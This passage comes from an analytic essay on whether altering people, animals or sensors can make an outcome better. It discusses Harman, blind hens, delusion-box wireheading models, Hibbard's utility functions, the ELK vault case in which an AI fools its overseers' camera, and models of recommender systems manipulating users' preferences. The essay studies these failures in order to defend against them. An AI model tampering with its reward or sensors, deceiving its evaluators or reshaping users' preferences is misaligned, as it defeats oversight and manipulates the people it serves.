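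Harman argues that the mother's later gladness can be reasonable. The mother might admit that her life would have gone better had she waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her son. The argument fails because it depends on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later, and that she will be no worse placed then to know or evaluate the facts. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and a well-informed future self is a kind of expert. But preferences can also depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. The girl of fourteen does not yet have a son to love, so she lacks the reason that her older self will have.

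The fourteen-year-old would be glad of her child whether she conceived now or waited and had a different child in her twenties. The reasoning that she will be glad of her choice therefore supports both options, so it must sometimes fail. Harman denies that it makes both reasonable, because conceiving at fourteen would still be much worse. Choosing the option that would make the person gladder does not solve the problem either. Harman imagines Mary, who is just managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. If Mary had the fifth child, she would be intensely glad of it, far more than she would ever be glad of having been prudent.

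Harman's most disputed example is a deaf baby whose parents could choose a cochlear implant that would let him hear. If they decline, he will probably grow into a happy deaf adult, shaped by deaf culture, and both he and they will be glad they declined. Harman accepts that this gladness would be reasonable but still thinks they should choose the implant. She concedes that this last claim is controversial, but her case against Reflection for Desires needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer deafness. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* reports a similar position from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who sees no inconsistency in being glad of one's own disability while choosing that one's children not have it.

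Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was right, but other facts can defeat that evidence. Her clearest example is a drug that would lead her to make terrible, seriously harmful choices while feeling happy with them and glad she took it. Misleading evidence, attachment to a person, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become can also defeat it. The last of these applies to some ordinary changes of character. Someone who enjoys challenging authority might join the army reserves, come to value obedience and be glad they joined. Harman does not consider this a good argument for enlisting, though she admits that it may sound like one.

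So a person's judgment doesn't automatically settle whether a change was good, whether they make it before or after the change. Harman lets predicted gladness correct a present wish to see a film, for example. For her, the answer depends on which outcome is better in the ways the person should care about when choosing. Her argument assumes that we can already tell which outcomes are better, but a response-dependent account was supposed to explain what makes them better.

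### Hens bred to be blind

Vasanti and the fourteen-year-old both exist before they change, whereas the newcomers in the airport town never minded the noise. Breeding can produce the same result in animals. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared sighted hens with hens that were blind from hatching because of a natural mutation. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that between 20 and 28 weeks of age the blind hens laid more eggs on less feed and had less damage to their feathers and combs. They did not peck at each other's feathers or eat each other, which are serious problems in crowded flocks.

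If blind hens suffer less, it seems that farmers who crowd their hens should prefer blind ones, but most people find the idea repellent. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson called this a conundrum, and *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* describes it as a tension between our intuitions and rational arguments. "Disenhancement" means removing an animal's capacities, in this case for its own benefit.

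Later evidence makes the practical question easier. Sandøe and colleagues, some of whom took part in the research, report two newer studies in which blind birds did badly. Blind chicks had trouble finding food and weighed less from two weeks of age. In one study, nearly 30% of the chicks in one blind line died in their first two weeks, against 4% of sighted chicks. Adult birds blind from hatching spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, against 21.2% for sighted birds. Blind birds also walked in circles, bumped into each other and kept less closely to the flock. Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens probably have worse lives than sighted hens, and suggest that the blind hens in the 1985 study looked well off partly because the sighted hens beside them injured each other so often.

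The philosophical question remains, because some other alteration might work. Blindness was supposed to stop the birds from wounding each other, which would remove a harm in the way that immunity to a disease does. It was also supposed to stop them from being distressed by a crowded shed, which would leave the shed as crowded as before. The animal scientist John Webster, whom Sandøe and colleagues quote, gives a purer example of the second kind of change: pigs engineered to lack perception and awareness, so that they would be less likely to suffer.

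Webster thinks such cases show that people should respect an animal's *telos*, its basic biological and psychological nature, as well as its welfare. Sandøe and colleagues reply that a hen bred blind has a different nature from a sighted hen, so keeping her in the dark does not violate it. Bernard Rollin, the philosopher who brought the term into this debate, accepted changing an animal's nature if this made the animal happier and harmed nobody else. Webster could instead compare the hen with her sighted ancestors, but he would then have to explain why a difference that does not matter to her or to anyone else should matter morally.

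Appeals to rights run into a similar difficulty. Blinding a sighted hen takes something from her, but a hen bred blind never had sight to lose. Without that breeding, a different hen would have existed instead, so nobody has made her worse off than she would have been. She also has no earlier self whose reactions could serve as a standard. Views based on satisfying preferences may be even more permissive than views based on pleasure. If breeders removed a hen's desire to explore, she would have no unsatisfied desire as a result, but she would lose the pleasure of exploring.

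According to *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"*, Thompson looked for the wrong in the people responsible, suggesting that the project displays vices such as arrogance, coldness and "calculating venality". That would explain why people recoil even when they cannot name a victim. It is less helpful for choosing between two sheds of hens when one contains less suffering.

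Sandøe and colleagues defend the view that only welfare matters, with two qualifications. An alteration can be better than current practice without being the right choice, and adopting it may be wrong if that discourages farmers from developing a better system. If an alteration improves welfare and no better option is likely, they put the burden of proof on those who object. That is reasonable for hens that injure each other less, but harder to accept for Webster's pigs. If the engineering left the pigs with no feelings, they would be better off by this standard than pigs that mostly suffer, and their welfare would no longer give the farmer any reason to provide more space.

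## Formal models of when changing people or sensors pays

Breeding blind hens or unfeeling pigs changes animals that might have had something to lose, whereas nobody would mind what altering a sensor does to the sensor itself. Sensors are therefore the easiest case for the narrower question of exactly when changing the affected system raises an optimizer's score. Mathematical models can answer this question because whoever builds one has to specify the score, the available actions and what the optimizer knows.

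### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) use a device they call the delusion box to model tampering. "Agent" is the usual word in this literature for an optimizer that acts and observes. Every observation passes through the box before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program that changes nothing at first, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observation at all. The box stands for anything that might give an agent this control, such as access to the clinic's blood tests in the well example.

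A reinforcement-learning agent's observation includes its reward, here a number between 0 and 1, so it can program the box to deliver 1 at every step. It doesn't know at first whether the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Trying to use the box is then worth at least *P*, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Honest work is worth at most *P·r̄* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

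> *P* > *P·r̄* + (1 − *P*), which simplifies to *P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. Being good at the task can delay the switch, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already yields the maximum. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores enough to become as sure as it needs to be. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", since not all are full proofs.

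They argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations and prefers to reach it quickly, so it programs the box to show the goal achieved. Another scores points for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to output something predictable. Both must replace their real observations to do this, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent only needs to overwrite its reward and can still observe everything else. A fourth agent, which scores points for learning about its environment, would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

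An agent that has taken over its reward may still have a reason to care about the world. In a further version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is keeping its code intact. The box already delivers full reward at every step, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code.

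### Scoring the inferred world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should score the world it infers and not the readings it receives. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then uses the model to work out what state the world is probably in, and scores that:

> *u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u<sub>q</sub>*(*h*, *z*)

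Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the learned model, and *z* is one possible history of the world's hidden states. The formula averages the scores of these possible histories, weighting each by its probability under the model. Because *h* includes the agent's own actions, an agent that had altered the blood tests would account for that and conclude that the villagers were still ill.

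Hibbard tests the idea in a tiny world with three on-off variables. The agent can observe two of them, and it scores 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. The hidden variable copies one of the visible ones a step late, so an agent that keeps watching always knows how to set the switch. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but if it does so for one step, it has to predict the variable it missed, and the prediction is wrong 1% of the time. The longer it overwrites its observations, the more errors accumulate. A reinforcement-learning agent would gain from overwriting a reward reading, but this agent would only lose information it needs, and Hibbard proves that it will not tamper with its observations.

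Hibbard acknowledges that the proof covers only this example. It also relies on the 1% of changes that are unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself, so it would have no reason to avoid the box or seek it out.

The agent also needs an accurate model. But *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, just as a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

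A harder requirement is that the designer must specify what to score before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's example, the score is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find what corresponds to John Smith and to his health in its learned model. Hibbard assumes that methods for doing this exist and does not go into detail.

### A diamond in a guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show how that matching could go wrong. In their example, an AI operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

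Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera. They also think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

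The predictor must represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. So the designers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure of the right answers.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's position and puts that into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. In the easy cases people's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favour the direct translator. If people ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it makes the same mistake. When a stronger AI later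 takes over the vault, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would convince a person, so the search will again favour tampering.

An agent that scores its inferred state of the world can take the same shortcut. If the variable it uses for "the diamond is safe" actually tracks "a person would think the diamond is safe", the agent is still scoring people's reactions.

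Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, without estimating how often it would. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, since the predictor already models the scene. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later restated the task as distinguishing two reasons for predicting that the cameras will show the diamond, either that it stays in place or that somebody tampers with the cameras. Researchers can try to do this in practice.

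### When the scorer is a human

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski divides the problem of agents that interfere with their own scoring into an easy part and a hard part. In the easy part, the scorer is software that the designers can build into the agent. An agent that tries to maximize whatever number its scorer will output gains by rewriting the scorer to output higher numbers. The solution is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its present scorer, which gives no extra credit to a future in which somebody has rewritten the scorer.

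In the hard problem, the scorer is a human, whom the designers can't build into the agent. They have to define "how much the human likes the plan" in some other way, and Demski thinks an agent can usually manipulate whatever definition they choose. The solution to the easy problem deals with an agent that wants to edit its own code, but it doesn't protect the villagers at the well if that code measures whether they mind being ill.

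Learning from examples does not avoid this problem. Suppose designers teach a system to build bridges by showing it labelled examples of bridges and other things. If the system scores its camera images, it can score well by playing itself a video of a bridge. If it scores its inferred model of the world, it should reject the video, since no bridge is there. But it might learn that "building a bridge" means producing whatever the people in its training had labelled as a bridge. This meaning fits the examples at least as well as the intended one, and no further example can rule it out, because it predicts every label.

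Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which bridges exist but nobody labels them, so that only one of the two meanings applies. But the system would have to describe those worlds in terms people understand, which is close to what the vault's designers wanted from their reporter.

### Preferences that an AI can change

When the scorer is a person whose preferences can change, a model has to include those changes. The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

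> *M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩

*S* is the set of states and *A* is the set of actions. The new element is Θ, the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how the person evaluates what happens, and each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The transition rule *T* gives the probabilities of the world's next state and the person's next cognitive state, both of which can depend on what the AI does.

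In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob initially gives doing nothing +10 and conspiracy theories −100. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives them +100 and doing nothing −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original views. Each version of Bob wants the AI to follow his current preferences even if they later change. No policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is best by the preferences of both versions.

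The designers therefore have to decide which Bob judges each step. One option is the real-time objective, which uses whichever Bob exists at that step:

> *U*<sub>RT</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

Here *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>* and θ<sub>*t*</sub> are the state of the world, the AI's action and Bob's cognitive state at step *t*. The sum runs over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon. The original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and the converted Bob scores each later one at +100.

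| Horizon (steps) | Total for doing nothing | Total for conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | **100** |
| 10 | 100 | **800** |

Converting Bob yields more total reward at any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have an objective much like this one, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

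The final-reward objective lets the person who exists at the end judge every step, so it replaces θ<sub>*t*</sub> in the formula with θ<sub>*H*</sub>. This is worse for Bob, because the version of him who objects no longer counts. After a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. The objective may still seem sensible, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare finished responses. A response that flatters or misleads the person before they judge it can score well. Both comparisons simplify how real systems work.

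For the real-time objective not to favor converting Bob, he must score the first exposure below −800 over ten steps, and below −8,900 over a hundred. This dependence on the horizon weakens one defense of the objective, which is that converting Bob really is best for him if the numbers are right. On that defense, he would give the first exposure a much lower score if he hated the prospect enough. Carroll and colleagues also point out that if the original Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, the converted Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop.

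The defence also assumes that points from different versions of a person are comparable. Another of their examples casts doubt on this. A person initially gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, but after being influenced gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over two steps, influencing the person and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25, while doing nothing twice scores 5 + 5 = 10. The AI therefore gains by moving the person to a state where they score both actions higher, although neither version of the person wants it to.

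A better formula for combining the scores would still treat alike some cases that many people judge differently. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges, but once she is exercising she is glad of them. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. As with Harman's examples of being glad afterwards, the difference depends on what the change is. Judging everything by the person's initial preferences, or by the preferences they would have had without the AI, would also treat Bob and Diana alike.

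### Longer and shorter horizons

Whether an AI influenced Bob depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the system did nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states the person goes through, compared with that baseline. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive only if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

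They prove that the real-time objective creates such an incentive in a whole class of cases, provided that the horizon is long enough. The class has two cognitive states, an original θ<sub>0</sub> and an influenced θ<sub>1</sub>. Nothing happens by chance, the person reaches θ<sub>1</sub> only if the AI takes a particular action, and there is no way back. Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless future, of following policy π from world state *s* and cognitive state θ. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the starting state and *s*<sub>1</sub> the state just after the influence. Theorem 1 concerns cases in which some policy π satisfies

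> *r̄*(π, *s*<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>) − max<sub>π′</sub> *r̄*(π′, *s*<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>0</sub>) > ε,

where π′ ranges over the policies that never influence the person and ε is a positive number. Whenever this holds, every best policy for a sufficiently long horizon influences the person. In words, if the influenced person can give higher scores on average than the original person ever would, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by influencing them.

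In the proof, getting the person to θ<sub>1</sub> takes a limited number of steps and loses the AI a limited number of points. After that the AI gains more than ε per step on average, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can change back, but the arithmetic is the same. The AI loses 110 points on the first exposure compared with doing nothing, and gains 90 on each later step.

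"Sufficiently long" could mean very long. If the converted Bob gave conspiracy theories 10.1 instead of 100, each later step would gain the AI only 0.1, and converting him would produce a net gain only after more than 1,100 steps. The theorem would still apply to a version of this Bob who couldn't change back, but a system that planned only fifty steps ahead wouldn't convert him.

Keeping horizons short can lead a system to choose badly, because it ignores later losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives an honest story 2 points and a clickbait story 3, but clickbait destroys the reader's trust, and every later story scores 0. A system with a horizon of one step picks clickbait. Over ten steps, though, starting with clickbait scores 3 points in total, while honest stories score 20. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons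 for exploring longer horizons.

Even then, the best ten-step plan, worth 21 points, is nine honest stories followed by one piece of clickbait, because the loss of trust only matters after the plan ends. A system that made a new ten-step plan before each story would keep postponing the clickbait and never show it.

A longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. A recommender that plans one step ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes weeks to make someone addicted, but one that plans months ahead might. So a designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could create an incentive to make users addicted. The incentive to influence people can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, influence is worthwhile for the system only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

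Designers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video to maximize the expected watch time for the rest of the session. Although the system chose one video at a time, that watch time depended on what it would recommend later. Carroll and colleagues argue that, in a simple set-up, if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, it will converge on the same behaviour as one that plans ahead.

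### Finding incentives in a diagram

DR-MDPs require numbers that designers rarely have. A causal influence diagram needs only a drawing of what affects what. It has a node for the optimizer's decision, a node for its score (called utility), and nodes for other things that matter, with an arrow from each node to whatever it directly affects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a test for diagrams with one decision. A diagram allows a control incentive on something, X, if and only if one can follow the arrows from the decision to the utility by a route that passes through X:

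> decision → … → X → … → utility

In the paper's student example, the criterion allows for control incentives on the student's test result and class attendance but not on illness, because no path from the decision to the utility runs through illness.

More exactly, the optimizer has this incentive, which later work calls an instrumental control incentive, when its best decision affects the expected score through X. That is the case if the expected score would change when X alone behaved as if the optimizer had made a different decision.

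A route shows only that such an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that for any diagram with such a route, at least one set of numbers produces the incentive. The proof makes every node on the route copy the one before it, so a decision of 1 produces a utility of 1. If X then behaves as though the decision had been 0, the utility falls to 0. With other numbers, the effects might cancel out and leave no incentive.

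If the score at the well depends on whether villagers report harm, a causal diagram will show a path from the plan through their reports to the score. The honest plan also affects the score this way, because purifying the water gives people less to report. A more useful diagram has separate nodes for the villagers' health and for how much they mind being ill. Purifying the water then changes the score through their health, while the drug that stops people from minding changes it through how much they mind. Someone still has to judge which path is acceptable, because the diagram does not settle that.

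An instrumental control incentive also differs from an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it. Suppose the AI makes a single choice for Bob, either to do nothing or to show him conspiracy theories for two steps. Doing nothing is best, with 20 points. But if the AI did nothing and Bob still changed as though he had seen the theories, he would judge the second step at −100 and the total would be −90. So the AI has an instrumental control incentive on Bob's mind, which is to keep it as it is. It has no influence incentive, because its best policy matches the inaction baseline.

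An influence incentive can also exist without a control incentive. For example, an AI rewarded only for behaving randomly may happen to change people's preferences. The AI gains nothing from the change, but Carroll and colleagues still count this as an influence incentive, because people change whenever the optimization succeeds.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

An influence incentive comes from an objective and a setting, and a particular system may not be able to exploit it. Carroll and colleagues call a person's cognitive state uninfluenceable in a given setting if no policy would change how it develops. The cognitive states of people who consult a chatbot only for train times might be uninfluenceable by it. Changing a person could also be possible without improving the system's score on its objective, as with Bob over two steps. And a system that could score higher by changing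 people might still not do it, because training did not lead it to behave that way.

A reader of Demski's work pressed this last point and thought that the whole problem of agents seizing their reward came from misunderstanding reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens whatever processes in a system led to the rewarded action, and the trained system does not have to pursue reward itself. Rewarding a system for making diamonds may produce one that cares about diamonds. On this view, designers should ask which sequence of rewards would produce the values they want, and the reader was confident that skilful training on human feedback would work.

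Demski agreed that reinforcement-learning agents do not by definition seek control of their reward, and said it is false to explain the problem by claiming that they do. Demski instead explained it by comparing two equally capable versions of a system, one that has learned to make diamonds and one that has learned how its trainers hand out reward. The second will predict the rewards at least as well as the first, so no pattern of rewards can count against it. Trainers could add examples in which they punish the system for tampering with its circuits, but it could still learn to manipulate the trainers.

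The reader answered that timing matters. If a system comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, learning about the training later might have almost no effect on it. The reader added that reinforcement learning changes how a system acts and does not select it for predicting reward. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, because deep neural networks seem to have all the competing tendencies from the start, so the order in which they learn things makes little difference. Demski thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning, and agreed that the effect of order deserved study.

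Neither of them cited an experiment. The reader is right that the models in this literature assume a successful optimizer. Theorem 1 describes the best policies, and training can reinforce a manipulative policy only if the system tries something like it. But Demski's reply requires only that the feedback is the same for both versions, not that the system wants reward. For the same reason, the vault's designers can't be sure which reporter they have trained.

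The objection also applies much less to systems that plan explicitly. The vault's AI compares sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest. It will tamper with the camera, even without any desire for approval, if its search includes a sequence that does so and scores it above every sequence that leaves the camera alone.

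## Judging harm by people as they were at a fixed time

An optimizer gains by changing a person's mind only if the changed mind affects its score. The most direct remedy is to ignore the person's later reactions and score every outcome by how they would have reacted at some earlier time. Their state at that time is the fixed reference state. This works like rigidification, which ties a definition of harm to people as they actually are now. A philosopher can make that tie with the word "actually", but a machine needs a way to calculate it.

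### Hibbard's repair

Hibbard worked out such a calculation. It starts from his formula for how person *d* would rate a possible future, on a scale from 0 to 1:

> *u<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*)(*h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*))

As before, *h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*) is what *d* experiences in the possible future *z′*, and *u<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*) represents the values *d* holds by then. The repair changes one symbol:

> *u<sub>d</sub>*(*z<sub>m</sub>*)(*h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*))

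Here *z<sub>m</sub>* is the history of the world up to time *m*, when the designers create the agent. This definition still evaluates people's future experiences, but it uses their values from time *m* to do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a villager would rate a future with clean water at 0.8 and one with illness at 0.2. After taking the drug that stops people from minding illness, the villager would rate illness at 0.9. Under the first formula, the drug therefore scores higher than clean water. Under the second, illness still scores 0.2 with or without the drug. The agent could still hand out the drug but would gain nothing by it, because no action after time *m* can change what the villager valued at time *m*.

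Hibbard has the agent get these ratings by simulation, because *d* as *d* was at time *m* no longer exists and the future being rated hasn't happened yet. First, a separate agent, which observes but doesn't act, learns a model of the world, including the people in it. The acting agent then runs two copies of the model. One contains the future being rated, and the other contains *d* as *d* was at time *m*. The agent turns the first copy into an interactive display, which the simulated *d* explores and rates. A simulated parent or guardian answers for a young child.

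The full version is a three-argument utility function:

> *u*(*h<sub>m</sub>*, *h<sub>x</sub>*, *h′*) = Σ<sub>*z′*</sub> *P*(*z′* | *h′*, *q<sub>m</sub>*) · (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*d*∈*D*</sub> *u<sub>d</sub>*(*h<sub>x</sub>*)(*h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*))

The first argument, *h<sub>m</sub>*, is the record of actions and observations from which the observing agent learned its model, *q<sub>m</sub>*. The second, *h<sub>x</sub>*, is the record up to the time the judges come from. The third, *h′*, is the record of the future they judge. *D* is the set of people, and |*D*| is their number. The formula averages everyone's rating of each possible future and weights the futures by their probability. In the original design, *h<sub>x</sub>* equals *h′*, so future people judge their own lives. Hibbard instead sets *h<sub>x</sub>* equal to *h<sub>m</sub>*.

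This removes the reward for altering the real *d*'s later opinions, but the simulated *d* can still change while exploring. In a future full of people who praise their brain surgery, those people might persuade the simulated *d* before it gives a rating. The agent would then have a reason to prefer futures that persuade visitors. Hibbard's time limit on the visit makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The display also has to reveal what matters, which is the same difficulty as with the reporter in the diamond vault example. Hibbard concedes that viewing a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects that people on the whole would still give catastrophes low ratings.

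### Current reward functions and frozen models

Researchers in reinforcement learning use a similar idea to stop agents from rewriting their own reward functions. The agent scores its plans with its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this current-RF (reward function) optimization in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and trace it to work from 2007.

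Their running example is an agent on a grid that pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the agent could rewrite its reward function to count rocks as diamonds. If it did this and pushed everything in, the new function would return 4. But the agent chooses using its present function, which scores that outcome at 1 − 3 = −2 and delivering only the diamond at 1, so it has no reason to rewrite anything.

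Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to people in the DR-MDP, their model of a person whose preferences an AI can change. At time *t* the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

> Σ<sub>*τ*=*t*</sub><sup>*t*+*H*−1</sup> *R*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*s<sub>τ</sub>*, *a<sub>τ</sub>*, *s*<sub>*τ*+1</sub>)

The person's cognitive state at the moment of planning, θ<sub>*t*</sub>, judges all *H* steps of the plan. At the next moment the agent makes a new plan and scores it by whatever the person has become. The anchor therefore holds still within each plan and moves between plans. In their initial-reward objective it never moves, because the person's first cognitive state, θ<sub>0</sub>, judges everything:

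> *U*<sub>IR</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

This objective gives the right answer for Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. When the original Bob is the judge, ten steps of doing nothing score 100 and ten steps of conspiracy theories score −1,000. Under the real-time objective, converting him is the best policy and scores 800.

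Engineers come close to this objective when they train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an AI's actions, and then freeze it while they train the AI to score well by it. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a frozen model usually mixes feedback from many people in different states of mind, rather than representing one person on one date. It also reproduces their mistakes. A model trained on clicks, for example, may predict that people prefer clickbait, and freezing the model preserves that error.

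### A reference human for bodies

Designers could apply the same anchor to bodies by using a reference human, someone with the kind of body the villagers had before the optimizer acted. A villager would count as harmed if the water they drink would make the reference human ill. The American labelling statute similarly specifies a test on rats, so a manufacturer can't avoid the word "poison" by immunizing its customers.

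The table applies this standard to the well example, next to a standard based on the villagers' earlier values. The last column assumes that, before the optimizer acts, the villagers object to being ill but not to being immune, and can see who would really be ill.

| Plan | Cost | Harm to the reference human | Harm by the villagers' earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purify the well | 50 | **−50** | −50 |
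| Make people immune | 10 | −210 | **−10** |
| Make people not mind | 5 | −205 | −205 |
| Alter the blood tests | 1 | −201 | −201 |

Both standards rule out the altered tests and the drug that stops people from minding, but they give different results for immunity. The reference-human standard scores immunity at −210, because the water would still sicken an unaltered person, so all 200 villagers count as harmed and the drug subtracts another 10. Vaccines would fail this standard for the same reason.

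If purifying the well cost 250 instead of 50, judging harm by the reference human would lead to a much worse decision. Purification would score −250, immunity −210 and doing nothing −200. The optimizer would therefore do nothing and let everyone fall ill, even though a drug costing 10 could have protected them.

Judging harm by a single reference human also gives wrong results for people who differ from that reference. Peanuts are harmless to most people, so an optimizer using a reference human without an allergy could serve them to a villager with a fatal one. Using each villager's own earlier body would solve this, but bodies age, and a sedative dose that was safe for someone at forty may be dangerous at eighty. The reference human is more useful when the aim is to make something safe for whoever comes along, such as a traveller who stops at the well.

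### Locking in preferences that are already distorted

The initial-reward objective protects Bob only if the AI meets him before his conversion. Carroll and colleagues also consider what happens if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. Ten steps of conspiracy theories then score 1,000 and ten steps of doing nothing score −1,000. If Bob returned to his original views, the AI's actions would still be scored by the converted Bob's preferences, so the best policy would be to convert him again, which is a case of lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences might not help, because the AI would have kept him converted and he would give the same answers.

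A more ordinary example of theirs is a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wants at the start. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Vasanti once thought that women had to put up with abuse. An assistant that judged harm by her views at that time would have had no reason to help her see the abuse as a violation of her rights.

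A frozen standard can also miss harmful changes in the person. In the earlier clickbait example, a trusting reader gives an honest story 2 points and clickbait 3, but after one piece of clickbait the reader gives every later story 0. If all ten stories are scored as the trusting reader would score them, ten pieces of clickbait get 30 points and ten honest stories get 20. The actual reader would give the first piece of clickbait 3 points and the other nine nothing. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that constant clickbait is the best policy under initial reward in their version of the case. The real-time objective, which did badly in Bob's case, would at least reflect the loss of trust.

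This failure depends partly on what the earlier person can judge. In the DR-MDP, a reward function scores states of the world and the AI's actions but cannot directly score a change in the person, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Hibbard's simulated judges explore a short period at the end of each possible future. If the disillusionment lasted until then, a trusting reader could see it and rate that future lower.

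### Derek the reluctant poet

An AI that uses initial reward can still have a reason to change people, even though the changed person's preferences don't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has one greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

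Every step is scored by the judgement of the Derek who wants to be a poet, so the AI's best policy is to make him one and keep encouraging him for as long as the system runs. As a poet, Derek would then rate each step at −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps, but none of this would enter the AI's score. The best policy would be the same if he hated poetry a thousand times as much.

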